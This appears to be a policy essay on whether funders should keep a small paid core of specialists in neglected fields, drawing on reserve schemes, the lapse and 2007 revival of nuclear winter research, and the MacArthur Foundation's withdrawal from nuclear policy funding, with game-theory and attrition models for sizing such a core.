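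Members rely on their ordinary jobs to keep the rest of their skills current, so their profession must still exist. Hospitals will need microbiologists whether or not anyone uses a biological weapon, and the UN can recruit younger ones as older ones retire. The Retiree Corps for nuclear testing in Nevada had no such successors. A research field that depends on a few foundations could also run out of successors. If a funder closes the field and expects its specialists to form a reserve, some may find related jobs in universities or government, but the next generation will have no jobs in the field to enter.

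An on-call reserve also depends on employers releasing its members when they are called. UNMOVIC was rotating its inspectors by the end of February 2003, about three months after the first ones arrived. An employer may lend a scientist for three months, but rebuilding a research field takes years. A reserve of nuclear specialists could therefore brief governments through a crisis, but it could do little to train successors unless some members changed jobs again. An emergency may also make members indispensable to their current employers. Few hospitals would release an infectious disease specialist during a pandemic, and a former nuclear analyst working on AI policy could be hardest to borrow when transformative AI seemed close.

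### Private attempts at a reserve

People in the effective altruism movement have tried to create something similar without a government. *Case for emergency response teams* proposed ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, to deal with large catastrophes. (Longtermists give great weight to effects on the distant future.) Its researchers and managers would stay on call and practise once a year in a war game, rather than work on the team full-time, because the most desirable members would have more useful things to do than wait. According to the proposal, they would also need an institution with legal backing, a way to show that they were credible, and a clear trigger.

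ALERT found people willing to join but did not become a working reserve. Manifund's *ALERT*, an appeal on a website that funds charitable projects, says that several organisers took up the idea in turn and dropped it as their circumstances changed. Earlier organisers had gathered reservists, and the appeal identified the difficulty as carrying out the plan. As a next step, it proposed finding out who could join immediately and having the keenest members ask their employers to release them in an emergency. Unlike UNMOVIC, which began with an office and money and then trained its roster, ALERT had volunteers but nobody whose lasting job was to organise them.

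Sentinel, a group that forecasts global catastrophes, tried to combine a permanent team with a reserve. It earlier described itself as having forecasters who would watch for danger and an emergency team that would act on their warnings. The *Sentinel Funding Memo* reported four people on the forecasting side and ten in the reserve, and its most ambitious budget would have added ten more reservists. On its website, Sentinel now calls itself a "foresight team" and mentions a leader for emergency response only as a possible hire. It publishes a weekly brief on global risks, and its forecasting seems to have lasted much better than its reserve.

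One reason may be that forecasters have something to do every week, whereas the reserve's job was hard to practise. Its possible tasks included building websites, gathering data in person, countering cyberattacks and persuading influential people to act. UNMOVIC could design a month-long course because it knew which country its inspectors would visit, which weapons they would look for and what the law allowed them to do. It also had the Security Council's authority, while a private team would need someone's permission to enter a laboratory or a disaster area.

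Fortune (2021) reported that IBM and the New York Academy of Sciences were developing a broader scheme, the International Science Reserve, in which scientists and companies would prepare for crises together. Involving companies early might make it easier to get their employees released in a crisis. A foundation that wanted a reserve of nuclear or pandemic specialists would probably do best to attach it to an organisation that already employs a few of them on regular work, and to get the other members' employers to agree in writing to release them.

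## Nuclear winter research after the Cold War

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities rose into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and blocked sunlight for months or years. Scientists published almost nothing on it from 1994 to 2006, and in 2007 a few of them revived the subject. Because the field came back after thirteen years without an office, a roster or a budget, a funder might wonder why a core is worth paying for.

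### How the field emptied

The term "nuclear winter" comes from a 1983 paper in *Science* by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. In their main scenario, the United States and the Soviet Union set off 5,000 megatons of nuclear weapons, and land temperatures fall to −20°C within about a month. Critics objected that the model had only one dimension, ignored climate feedbacks and dealt poorly with how rain removes smoke.

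*How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes how other scientists then tested the idea. In 1983, the Soviet researchers Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov used a three-dimensional model and also found freezing temperatures on land. In 1986, the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) published a book-length study of the physical and atmospheric effects. Toon says it supported his group's results, though two of its six editors had co-written the 1983 paper.

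In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) counted eleven comprehensive studies over about eight years, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia. The publications they reviewed peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987 and essentially stopped by 1994. Their review left out narrower papers, but Robock and colleagues, who worked in the field, also know of no climate modelling on the subject during the gap that followed.

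Scouras and colleagues mainly blame the end of the Cold War, but most of the decline they counted came earlier, while the superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads. Their other explanations fit the timing better: scientists could not settle the uncertainties, officials saw no practical response short of deep disarmament, and some suspected Sagan of using the theory to campaign for it.

Conn (2016), in *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon*, asked two of the scientists why they had left. Robock, a climate scientist who joined the field in 1984, had a couple of years of funding from the Defense Nuclear Agency to study how smoke from forest fires cooled the ground. He says the agency stopped paying after the results supported the theory, though that may not have been its reason. Toon says his group had done what it could with the models it had, and the hole in the ozone layer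 needed attention. NASA, where he worked, had also forbidden its climate modelling groups to help.

### A reporter's question

The revival began when India and Pakistan were threatening each other over Kashmir, and a reporter asked Toon what a nuclear war between them would do to the rest of the world. He said the effects elsewhere would probably be small. He felt guilty about answering without checking, so he spent a year or two of his free time estimating how many weapons the two countries had and how much smoke those weapons could produce.

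Toon brought in Turco, but they didn't want to publish without a proper climate model. Toon knew that Robock had a good one for volcanic eruptions, so he and Turco approached him at an autumn meeting of the American Geophysical Union. Kurtulik also recounts this in an article for Rutgers, Robock's university.

The participants' accounts name five people on the team. Turco, Toon, Robock and Stenchikov, who had since moved to Rutgers, had all worked on nuclear winter in the 1980s, and Luke Oman was Robock's graduate student. By then Pollack and Sagan had died, and Aleksandrov had disappeared in Spain in 1985. The team had no grant for nuclear winter, and Scouras and colleagues found that National Science Foundation grants awarded for other subjects supported the work.

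The team imagined a war in which India and Pakistan each dropped fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, on cities. They assumed each bomb would burn about 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel in each area from its population density. They calculated that the fires would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere.

Robock and colleagues put the soot into ModelE, a climate model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, and simulated the following decade. Average global temperature dropped by about 1.25°C and stayed that low for several years, and precipitation fell by about 10%. The cooling is too mild to count as a nuclear winter, but they say it would make the world colder than at any time in recorded history.

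The effect also lasted much longer than earlier models could have shown. Sunlight heated the soot and lifted it higher, so about a third of it was still in the air after seven years, whereas volcanic particles drop to a third of their original amount in about one year. Another group had simulated this lifting in 1985, but their model extended only to an altitude of 32 kilometres and they could run it for only 40 days.

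### What climate modelling had kept

Climate scientists had spent the gap improving their models for reasons unrelated to nuclear war. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's 1983 model had two vertical layers, while ModelE had 23, reaching an altitude of 80 kilometres, as well as a full ocean and a module for tracking particles. Volcano research had also helped, because the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo showed how particles in the stratosphere affect the climate. A small nuclear winter group funded throughout the 1990s could not have built anything comparable.

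| What the work needed | Who had kept it | Condition after the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A climate model with an ocean and a deep atmosphere | Climate modellers | Far better than in the 1980s |
| Knowledge of particles in the stratosphere | Volcano and aerosol researchers | Better |
| Experience of estimating smoke from burning cities | Turco and Toon, and the published papers | Much the same |
| Data on the fuel in modern cities | Nobody | Old or missing |
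| Studies of how fires spread through large cities | Nobody | Missing |

The veterans' contribution was smaller but hard to replace. Any climate modeller could have put soot into ModelE, yet none had done so. Toon and Turco knew that the question was worth asking, and they knew how to make a first estimate of the smoke and whose model to borrow. They also had a written record of the field's open questions in a review they had published in 1990 with their co-authors on the 1983 paper.

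The four veterans were in effect a reserve, though nobody kept a list of them. Universities paid them to do related work, which kept their skills current, as UN weapons inspectors' ordinary jobs did. Unlike the inspectors, they had no permanent office to call them up, and a reporter did so instead.

### What was missing

Toon told Conn that nobody had measured how much fuel large cities contain or studied how fires would spread through them after a nuclear attack. Older surveys were of limited use because buildings had changed. Several skyscrapers in Dubai, for example, had caught fire because of flammable foam in their cladding. In 2024, Scouras and colleagues still listed fuel, urban fires and local weather among the main gaps, and thought researchers had relied on broad assumptions because their budgets were small.

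The pause probably did harm by leaving these gaps. Waiting improved the climate modelling because computers became much faster. Fuel surveys did not need faster computers, and a few researchers with a modest grant could have done them in the 1990s. Climate modellers had no reason to do this work, so nobody did. A small core of nuclear winter researchers would have been most useful for collecting such data.

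The pause also left the public with worse advice. When the reporter called, one of the world's few experts gave an answer that his own calculations later contradicted. It is harder to say whether a better answer would have changed what any government did. Robock and colleagues believe that nuclear winter research helped end the superpowers' arms race, citing statements by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it had a significant effect on policy.

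The field was still struggling after the new papers came out in 2007. *Science*, which had published the 1983 paper, had not been interested in them. *Nature* had asked the team to combine them, and its reviewer had then found the result too long. After a European journal accepted them, Toon and Robock took lists of unanswered questions to every agency they could think of. According to Robock, the Department of Homeland Security would fund a study of one terrorist bomb in New York but not of a war between India and Pakistan. For about ten years the team used money for other subjects, such as volcanoes, to do what little work on nuclear winter it had time for.

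The restart time therefore depends on what counts as a restart. The veterans produced a striking new result within a few years, but they needed another decade to find the money for a larger team that could study crops, fisheries and urban fires.

### The dispute over soot

A 2014 study by Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and a fourth author found that this kind of war would cool the world by 1.1°C in the first year and by 1.6°C after five years. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory used the same war scenario and climate model, but simulated the fire in detail instead of assuming how much soot would rise. Much less soot reached the stratosphere, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

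Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was not typical of those a nuclear attack would cause in a dense Indian or Pakistani city. The two sides disagree mainly about how much fuel there would be and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm, whose powerful updraught carries smoke higher. In 2020, a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found more cooling than Reisner's group had, but the cooling did not last as long as Mills's group had found. Robock and colleagues count the Livermore paper among those with "very similar results" to their own, while Scouras and colleagues place it between the two sides and regard the science as unsettled.

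Both groups used the same climate model, which the veterans had borrowed, so the model cannot explain their disagreement. They disagree because they treated the fires and the fuel differently, and nobody had studied these properly during the gap or for years after it.

The dispute also shows a weakness in how the field restarted. In the 1980s, the field included sceptics, such as Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who argued that the effect would be more like autumn than winter. Toon still thinks their model run was far too short to show this. The four veterans who returned had all supported the original theory, and in 2016 Robock complained that nobody had tried to prove the new results wrong. The first serious challenge came eleven years after the 2007 papers. Five people were enough to restart the research, but they could not provide independent criticism of it. A funder choosing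 a core should therefore include someone who doubts the field's main result.

### Grants and official studies since 2017

In 2017, a programme manager at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, called Robock for advice about a project on climate intervention. Robock asked whether the foundation would consider funding nuclear winter research instead. It gave his and Toon's team $2.98m that year and another $3m in 2020. In their proposal, Robock and Toon said the team included many of the pioneers of the 1980s as well as new colleagues.

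By 2023, the grants had led to 18 journal articles, including one on food supplies after the India–Pakistan war the team had modelled in 2007. By the fifth year after such a war, the amount of maize and wheat available worldwide would be 13% lower. These results still depend on the disputed estimate of 5 million tonnes of soot.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, started its own programme, which Rutgers University puts at $4m. Its grants in 2022 came to about $3.6m, of which $1m went to Robock and Toon's team. That team received almost three quarters of the roughly $9.5m that the two funders gave between 2017 and 2022. It had the most experience, but more money for other groups might have settled the dispute over soot sooner.

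Congress also ordered the National Academies, in the defence authorisation act for 2021, to study the environmental effects of nuclear war, including how well current models deal with fires and what soot would do to weather, agriculture and ecosystems. Toon had complained to Conn that the academies had produced nothing on nuclear winter since the 1980s. Robock's group gave presentations to the study in 2023, and the academies published their report in 2025. Scouras and colleagues thought the order reflected the concern of a few members of Congress, and saw little wider interest there or in the executive branch.

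The UN General Assembly created an Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War in December 2024. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, China voted for it and the United States abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The panel has 21 members and covers subjects from radiation to economics, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The UN's last comparable study dates from 1988.

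Nakamitsu (2025), in *Remarks at the First Meeting of the Independent Scientific Panel*, welcomed the panel's members to New York on 4 September 2025. The Japan Times reported that they would meet every three months and that their seven working groups would examine existing papers and other research. A small number of teams wrote most of the existing papers on the climate. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) lists a session in Geneva in mid-September 2026, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published on 3 November, describes the panel's work as still under way. The General Assembly expects the panel's report in 2027.

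### What one revival can show

The history of nuclear winter research shows that a field can restart without a paid core. Keeping a core of three researchers from 1994 to 2006, at $200,000 a year each, would have cost $7.8m, more than Open Philanthropy's two grants together. To justify that cost, the researchers would have had to collect the missing data on cities and fires, since the climate models improved without a paid core.

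Nuclear winter research had unusual advantages, however. Climate science, a much larger and publicly funded field, needed almost the same tools and employed the same people. The main results were available in libraries, and the early work required neither access to secret sites nor the trust of officials. Specialists who verify treaties or hold unofficial talks with Russian counterparts have no similar related field to maintain their data and contacts.

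The gap also fit within a single career. Toon was 36 when the 1983 paper appeared. In 2007, he turned 60 and Turco turned 64. If the gap had lasted twice as long, both men would have been in their seventies when the work restarted, and the field might have had to rely on people who knew the earlier research only from the papers.

Even with these advantages, the revival depended on luck. A reporter happened to call Toon, who felt bad about his answer, and the first large grant came from a phone call about something else. Without these chance events, the revival might have come later or not at all.

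Nuclear winter research is a poor guide to a closed field's chances of revival. The case is easy to find because the field came back and its veterans gave interviews and wrote its history. If the last experts in another field retired before anyone asked them a question, there would probably be no such history. Nine similar fields could have died for every one that revived, and the story of nuclear winter research would look the same. To estimate the odds, someone would have to list the fields that lost their funding around 1990, without knowing what became of them, and then count how many had returned.

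## Funding for nuclear policy after the MacArthur Foundation's exit

Nuclear winter research survived on money meant for other subjects, but nuclear policy has no large neighbouring science to draw money from and depends on a few foundations. One of the largest, the MacArthur Foundation, decided in 2020 to leave the field and had done so by 2024. It spent $460m on nuclear security over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges* page.

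The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear policy is probably the best recent evidence of what happens when a big funder leaves a catastrophic-risk field where work remains, though its stated reasons for leaving did not involve AI.

### Why MacArthur left

From 2015, the MacArthur Foundation ran its nuclear programme as a "Big Bet", a large, time-limited effort to end the production of material that can be used in weapons and eliminate stockpiles of it. By its own count, the foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8m between 2014 and 2020.

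At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation decided to stop funding nuclear policy work, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It emailed its grantees in February 2021, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. MacArthur's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that the foundation "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time it had set.

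Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that people had been working on this problem since the 1960s and that expecting a breakthrough within five or ten years could be unrealistic. Krepon complains more broadly in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that people judge arms control by what happens and overlook the disasters that don't. Both men spent their careers in the field, but they have a point about how to measure success. A funder who judged a small core by the treaties it helped bring about would have grounds to close it in most years.

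MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, defended ending programmes on the grounds that a foundation that never ends one cannot change with the times or take on different grantees. This is a good reason to leave some fields, but it does not help a foundation choose which ones.

### The final grants

MacArthur gave its grantees about three years' notice and spent roughly $30m on the way out, in what it called a capstone. It hired the consultants ORS Impact to evaluate the result. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024, about half of them with grantees. The evaluators assessed most of the money under four headings:

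| Purpose of the grants | Grantees | Amount | Evaluators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the field's main organisations going | 10 | $12.8m | Good progress |
| Bring in new people and organisations | 13 | $5.5m | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | 5 | $4.3m | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | 5 | $3.1m | Some progress |

Half the money therefore went to something like a core, in flexible grants that averaged nearly $1.3m. The other half started work that needed funding for longer than MacArthur was offering. The evaluators noted that two years was little time for rigorous research on deterrence, and newcomers were entering the field just as its largest foundation funder left. There was still a case for recruiting them, because the same people had led the field for decades and would need successors when they retired.

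### How much of the field's money it supplied

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47m a year, with about $15m, or a third, from MacArthur. In MacArthur's biggest years, its share was probably closer to half. Alexandra Toma worked at the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations, and used its data, but the views in the paper were her own.

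Nobody should lean hard on the yearly totals. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, copies these from the group's database:

| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9m |
| 2017 | $72.9m |
| 2018 | $83.7m |
| 2019 | $49.8m |
| 2020 | $33.5m |
| 2021 | $27.2m |

Another count, from the Peace and Security Funding Index, gives only $51.9m for 2018. The two counts may use different definitions of nuclear work, and a multi-year grant can inflate the total for the year in which a foundation awards it. The latest years may also have been incomplete when someone copied the figures. The end of MacArthur's funding can't explain the fall to $27.2m, because the foundation was still making capstone grants.

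Toma expected total funding to hold steady until 2023. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had announced a nuclear programme of around $10m a year, and MacArthur's final grants came to about the same. After that, she expected a shortfall of about $5m a year. She thought this figure understated the harm, because several organisations MacArthur supported had few other major funders, and its grants were large, flexible and long-term. She had "very high confidence" that its exit would cause a massive brain drain, which might be irreversible.

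### What happened to organisations and staff

According to the interviews, nearly half of the ten main organisations had found some replacement money by the time the capstone ended, and the rest were looking. Most were anxious but hopeful. A couple thought that their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple felt confident.

The harm to each organisation depended on who else funded it. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that his group was "very stable" and would adjust. Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said the exit was already disruptive.

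Newcomers seem to have fared worse than institutions. A few grantees told the MacArthur Foundation's evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because money was short and working conditions were poor. These are impressions, and the evaluators did not publish a count of jobs lost, but one would expect established staff to keep their posts and recent recruits to leave when a field shrinks. A funder who checked only whether the institutes were still open would miss these departures.

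The evaluation came too early to test Toma's prediction of a brain drain. Its interviews ended in July 2024, when grantees were still finishing the last projects, so it would not include any analyst who left in 2025 for lack of a new contract.

### The funders who stayed or arrived

In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which has funded nuclear work since the early 1980s, announced a consortium with Longview, the funder PAX sapiens, an anonymous donor and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. The members pledged $10.2m over two years, including up to $4m from Carnegie, according to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, said people might look back on this as the time the field "was revitalized", Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke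 risks* (2025) reports.

The pledge comes to $5.1m a year, almost exactly the shortfall Toma had forecast. However, Carnegie and Longview were already funding the field and might have spent some of the money on it anyway.

The consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications and produced 12 awards worth $5.44m, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined at the same time. The promising proposals alone totalled more than $68m, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page, so the consortium could fund about 8% of them by value. The consortium held a second call in spring 2026.

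All 12 awards are for projects, including wargames about limited nuclear strikes, an estimate of China's stock of weapons material, and a study of whether anyone could verify that no nuclear weapons are in orbit. The average award is about $450,000. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) envisaged two-year projects, and over that period the average award pays for roughly one senior researcher with overheads. MacArthur's grants to the main organisations were nearly three times as large, and the recipients could spend them on rent, junior staff or anything else they needed to stay open. Project grants keep specialists busy but are less effective at keeping an institution ready for work that nobody has requested yet.

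Carnegie also funds more lasting things, such as training and contacts between experts. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists 20 grants, eight of which are contributions to the consortium's projects. The other twelve include $320,000 for the Scoville fellowship, which prepares newcomers for careers in the field, and $350,000 for unofficial talks between American and Russian experts. Three grants mainly for training specialists come to about $1m, an eighth of the total. According to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page, Longview's fund also runs fellowships and helps key organisations sustain themselves.

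Adding the $3.2m in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) and the other members' share of the consortium's awards gives nearly $14m in grants announced between October 2025 and January 2026. This total leaves out whatever Longview and others gave separately, and many of the grants cover more than one year, so it can't be compared directly with Toma's $47m. The field still exists, and Carnegie now describes itself as its largest private funder. But Carnegie has given about $180m since 1983, far less than MacArthur gave in fewer years.

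### Arguments for leaving because of AI

By August 2026, MacArthur Foundation's *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026) page listed "AI Opportunity" among the foundation's Big Bets. Nothing suggests that MacArthur swapped nuclear policy for AI, but a funder with short AI timelines might do so deliberately.

The argument that the money would do more good on AI is persuasive for moving most of a nuclear policy budget, but weaker for moving the part that funds a small core. The first few million dollars in a field usually do more than the last few million, and moving the core's budget would take the first few million from nuclear policy to add a little to a much larger effort on AI. A funder could reasonably disagree if they think AI work is still desperately short of money and are nearly sure when advanced AI will arrive.

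A private core may still be needed despite much larger government funding, which Toma puts at $63.4bn a year from the US government against the field's tens of millions. She points out that governments invest heavily in weapons capabilities for narrow reasons of national security, and that someone outside should be able to check them. The government's capacity for diplomacy may also be shrinking. *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a loss of the trained people, routines and professional relationships that a government needs before it can negotiate. In *The End of Arms Control?*, an opinion article from the day the last US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear arsenals expired, vanden Heuvel (2026) accused the Trump administration of having gutted the State Department of its nuclear diplomats. Both sources are critics of the policy. If they are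 right, the government is losing the people who negotiate limits on weapons while keeping those who build them. For a few years, a private institute may be able to hire some of those former officials.

A more hopeful argument for leaving is that fields recover when money returns. Nearly 500 applications for 12 grants suggest that plenty of people will still work on nuclear risk if someone pays them. But Carnegie, Longview, Ploughshares Fund and others stayed in the field throughout, so the applications don't show how a field recovers after losing everything. Toma warns that recreating a field from scratch is much harder than repairing an existing one. An open call also attracts people who can write a good proposal, and a Russian general may or may not be willing to talk to them.

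AI tools could make it faster to rebuild a field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that the leading systems can already search and summarise large bodies of text and analyse technical material, though unevenly. A newcomer with such a system might absorb thirty years of treaty documents in months. This should lower the cost of restarting any part of a field that exists on paper, but the tools would help less with tacit knowledge and very little with personal trust. A funder would also need to rebuild mainly if AI progress turns out slower than expected, and in that case the tools will be less capable than the funder had assumed.

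Last, funding for a temporary core can become permanent. Toma, who has closed an organisation herself, writes that funders keep favourite grantees on "philanthropic life-support" out of ego, habit or friendship, giving them enough to exist but too little to do their work well. She says that some groups should merge or wind down. Anybody planning a core should take her warning seriously, because a cheap core and an organisation on life support can look identical in the accounts. Regularly testing whether the core can still train people would help funders tell them apart, as would setting an end date after which they have to justify the funding again.

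### Arguments for keeping a core

Keeping a core is useful if the funder is wrong about when advanced AI will arrive. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that nobody has enough evidence to settle on a date and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. On Forethought's site, he writes that this has even more implications for the portfolio of work people pursue together than for what any one person does. The forum version of a Forethought essay, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, adds that delaying some of the work that matters on long timelines would do harm. Both essays are about work on AI, so applying them to nuclear policy is an inference, although the logic carries over.

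Health and education are surely already hedged against long AI timelines, because most governments and foundations behave as if AI will take decades. Nuclear policy is less protected. It has so few private funders that one funder's change of mind can remove a third of the money, and funders who talk to each other may change their minds together. The discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the claim that people working professionally on the AI transition are already hedging strongly against its coming early. If so, they are the group least likely to be hedging against its coming late.

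Nuclear risk may also grow as AI advances. The Federation of American Scientists, which does nuclear work itself, warns that AI may shorten the time available to respond to a crisis and make failures harder to correct. The Future of Life Institute funded its study. A president with less time to judge a warning has more need of advisers who understand the other side's arsenal. This argument for keeping nuclear expertise does not depend on long AI timelines.

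Its weakness is that it may justify only the nuclear work that touches AI. AI funders could pay for that work directly, and Carnegie has given $400,000 for a programme that trains people in both subjects. Combining the two is a sensible way to spread the cost, but if every grant has to involve AI, the field will gradually lose people who know older subjects, such as how inspectors count warheads.

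The argument that a small core preserves trust and access is probably the hardest to rebut. Valerie Chang, who led MacArthur's nuclear programme, told Inside Philanthropy (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*) that early grantees worked with Russian counterparts when the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear material poorly protected. Their work contributed to the US programme that helped to secure it. MacArthur had funded international security since 1984, so some of them had years to get to know each other before anyone needed their help. This is a foundation's account of its own success, and such contacts are of little use when governments forbid them. But they are cheap to maintain. Carnegie's $350,000 grant for talks between American and Russian experts is smaller than its average grant, and if the contacts lapsed, a later funder could not make up the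 lost years however much it spent.

Each funder's departure makes the next one more harmful. Toma notes that other funders had left before MacArthur, which the evaluators called the largest foundation "left" in the field. When MacArthur left, many of its grantees could still turn to Carnegie or Longview. If those two also left, their grantees would have almost nobody to ask, and losing the same amount of money would end careers and institutions that had survived the earlier cut. But this reasoning places the heaviest duty on the funders who have stayed longest, which gives every funder a reason to leave early.

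### Who pays for the core

Economists call it a free-rider problem when each funder hopes another will pay for the core. This problem arises even among purely altruistic funders, because each has other uses for its money.

Suppose two funders each put the chance of long timelines at 30%. In the two-stage example, a core costs $25m and saves $115m if timelines are long, so it is worth $34.5m on average. A funder who pays for it alone gains $9.5m on average, while one who waits for the other to pay gains $34.5m. If neither pays, neither gains anything.

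Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the two funders decide separately and neither is the obvious one to pay, the stable outcome is for each to pay with a probability of 9.5/34.5, or about 28%, because paying and waiting are then equally good. The chance that nobody pays is about 53%. With five funders it rises to 67%, because each has more reason to expect another to pay. So a core that every funder considers worth its full cost could still be more likely to lose its funding than to keep it.

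Toma says that nuclear funders have shared information for decades, and one lesson MacArthur's staff drew from the exit was that the remaining foundations should keep coordinating. Talking helps less if the funders disagree about AI timelines. The funder with the longest timelines has the most to gain from keeping a core, so it seems fair for that funder to pay the most. But this gives the other funders a reason to overstate their confidence in short timelines.

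A shared fund can solve the problem if its members make binding commitments. In the 2025 consortium, which Carnegie coordinates, each member instead keeps full control of its own grant decisions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. In the first round, Longview supported ten of the 12 projects, Carnegie eight, PAX sapiens five and Founders Pledge one. This arrangement lets funders with different preferences share applications, but they could all still decline to fund a dull but necessary institute.

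A stricter version would collect pledges that take effect only if together they cover the full cost of the core. Five funders could each promise $1m a year on condition that the other four did the same. No member could then withdraw and rely on the others to pay, because its withdrawal would end the fund, and the member would lose a core it valued at far more than its own share. For this to work, the members would have to be willing to let the fund fail if one of them withdrew.

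An endowment would remove the need to agree on funding every year. At a return of 4% after inflation, $125m would pay for a core costing $5m a year indefinitely. MacArthur's nuclear Big Bet, including the capstone, distributed a similar amount, $130.2m, to 94 organisations, according to Inside Philanthropy. Spending that money on an endowment would have meant doing far less at the time. An endowment would also lock the money up even if AI soon made the core pointless. A ten-year fund makes more sense for a hedge. It would need about $41m at the same return, and donors could get any remaining money back under its rules if the core was no longer needed.

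A funder that is determined to leave can still reduce its grants gradually to the cost of keeping a core, and hold them there until someone else takes over. MacArthur went from about $15m a year to about $10m and then to nothing. The first lesson its staff drew was to plan concretely for the end at the start and to tell people about it clearly. Such a plan could name the posts and relationships hardest to replace, and the funder that had agreed to take on each one. For any post without a new funder, the last grant could run for several years beyond the exit, giving a junior analyst time to become someone another foundation wanted to hire.

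## How many people a small research field needs to survive

A foundation that cuts its grants to the cost of a core has to decide how many people to keep in it. The calculation in this section uses an imagined field of 300 people, divided into ten specialties of thirty. In nuclear policy, the specialties might include estimating foreign stockpiles, verifying treaties and holding unofficial talks with Russia. The calculation is illustrative, because nobody has measured most of its inputs for a real field, but it shows which assumptions matter most.

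The core has to keep at least one expert in every specialty until the world needs the field again. It then has to grow quickly enough to be useful, which usually takes more people than survival does.

### Keeping every specialty alive

Suppose each expert has a 10% chance of leaving every year and nobody replaces those who go. The chance that a particular expert is still there after ten years is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. If experts leave independently of each other, the chance that all seven experts in a specialty have gone is 0.65 to the power of seven, or about 5%. In general:

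chance of losing one specialty = (1 − sᵗ)ⁿ

chance of losing at least one of k specialties = 1 − [1 − (1 − sᵗ)ⁿ]ᵏ

Here, s is the yearly chance that an expert stays, t is the number of years and n is the number of experts in each specialty.

Seven experts are enough for one specialty, but if a field has ten specialties with seven experts each, the chance of losing at least one specialty is 40%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 13 experts per specialty, or 130 people in total, which is more than two fifths of the original field.

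| Yearly chance of leaving | Years of waiting | Experts needed for a single specialty | Experts needed in each of ten | Whole core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 13 | 130 |
| 10% | 15 | 13 | 23 | 230 |
| 15% | 10 | 14 | 25 | 250 |

At 15% attrition a year, the core would have to be almost as large as the field, so a funder who expects a long wait has to replace people as they leave. If a trained successor always takes over within a year, a specialty disappears only when all its experts leave in the same year. With four experts, the chance of that is one in 10,000 each year, so the chance of losing any of ten specialties over ten years is about 1%. The core then needs 40 people instead of 130.

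Most successors would take longer to train. Suppose a newcomer needs three years on average to become an expert, and can learn only while at least one expert remains. A birth–death process, a method biologists use to work out how long small populations last, then gives an estimate of the risk. With five posts in each specialty, the core has about a 6% chance of losing a specialty within ten years, and with six posts about 2%. Six posts in each specialty make a core of 60, about 14 of them in training at any time.

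Hiring apprentices before anyone leaves would shorten the gap. A group of 40 experts loses four a year, and training a replacement takes three years, so the group needs about 12 apprentices. A core of 52, including apprentices, could therefore be about as safe as one of 60 if the right apprentice is ready when a post opens, which won't always happen.

Experts can also cover a second specialty, provided they practise it. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026), a report on the American nuclear security workforce, recommends cross-training, secondments and capturing the expertise of people about to retire. If each of 65 people covered two specialties, every specialty would have 13 experts, and the chance of losing any specialty within ten years would stay below 4% even without replacements.

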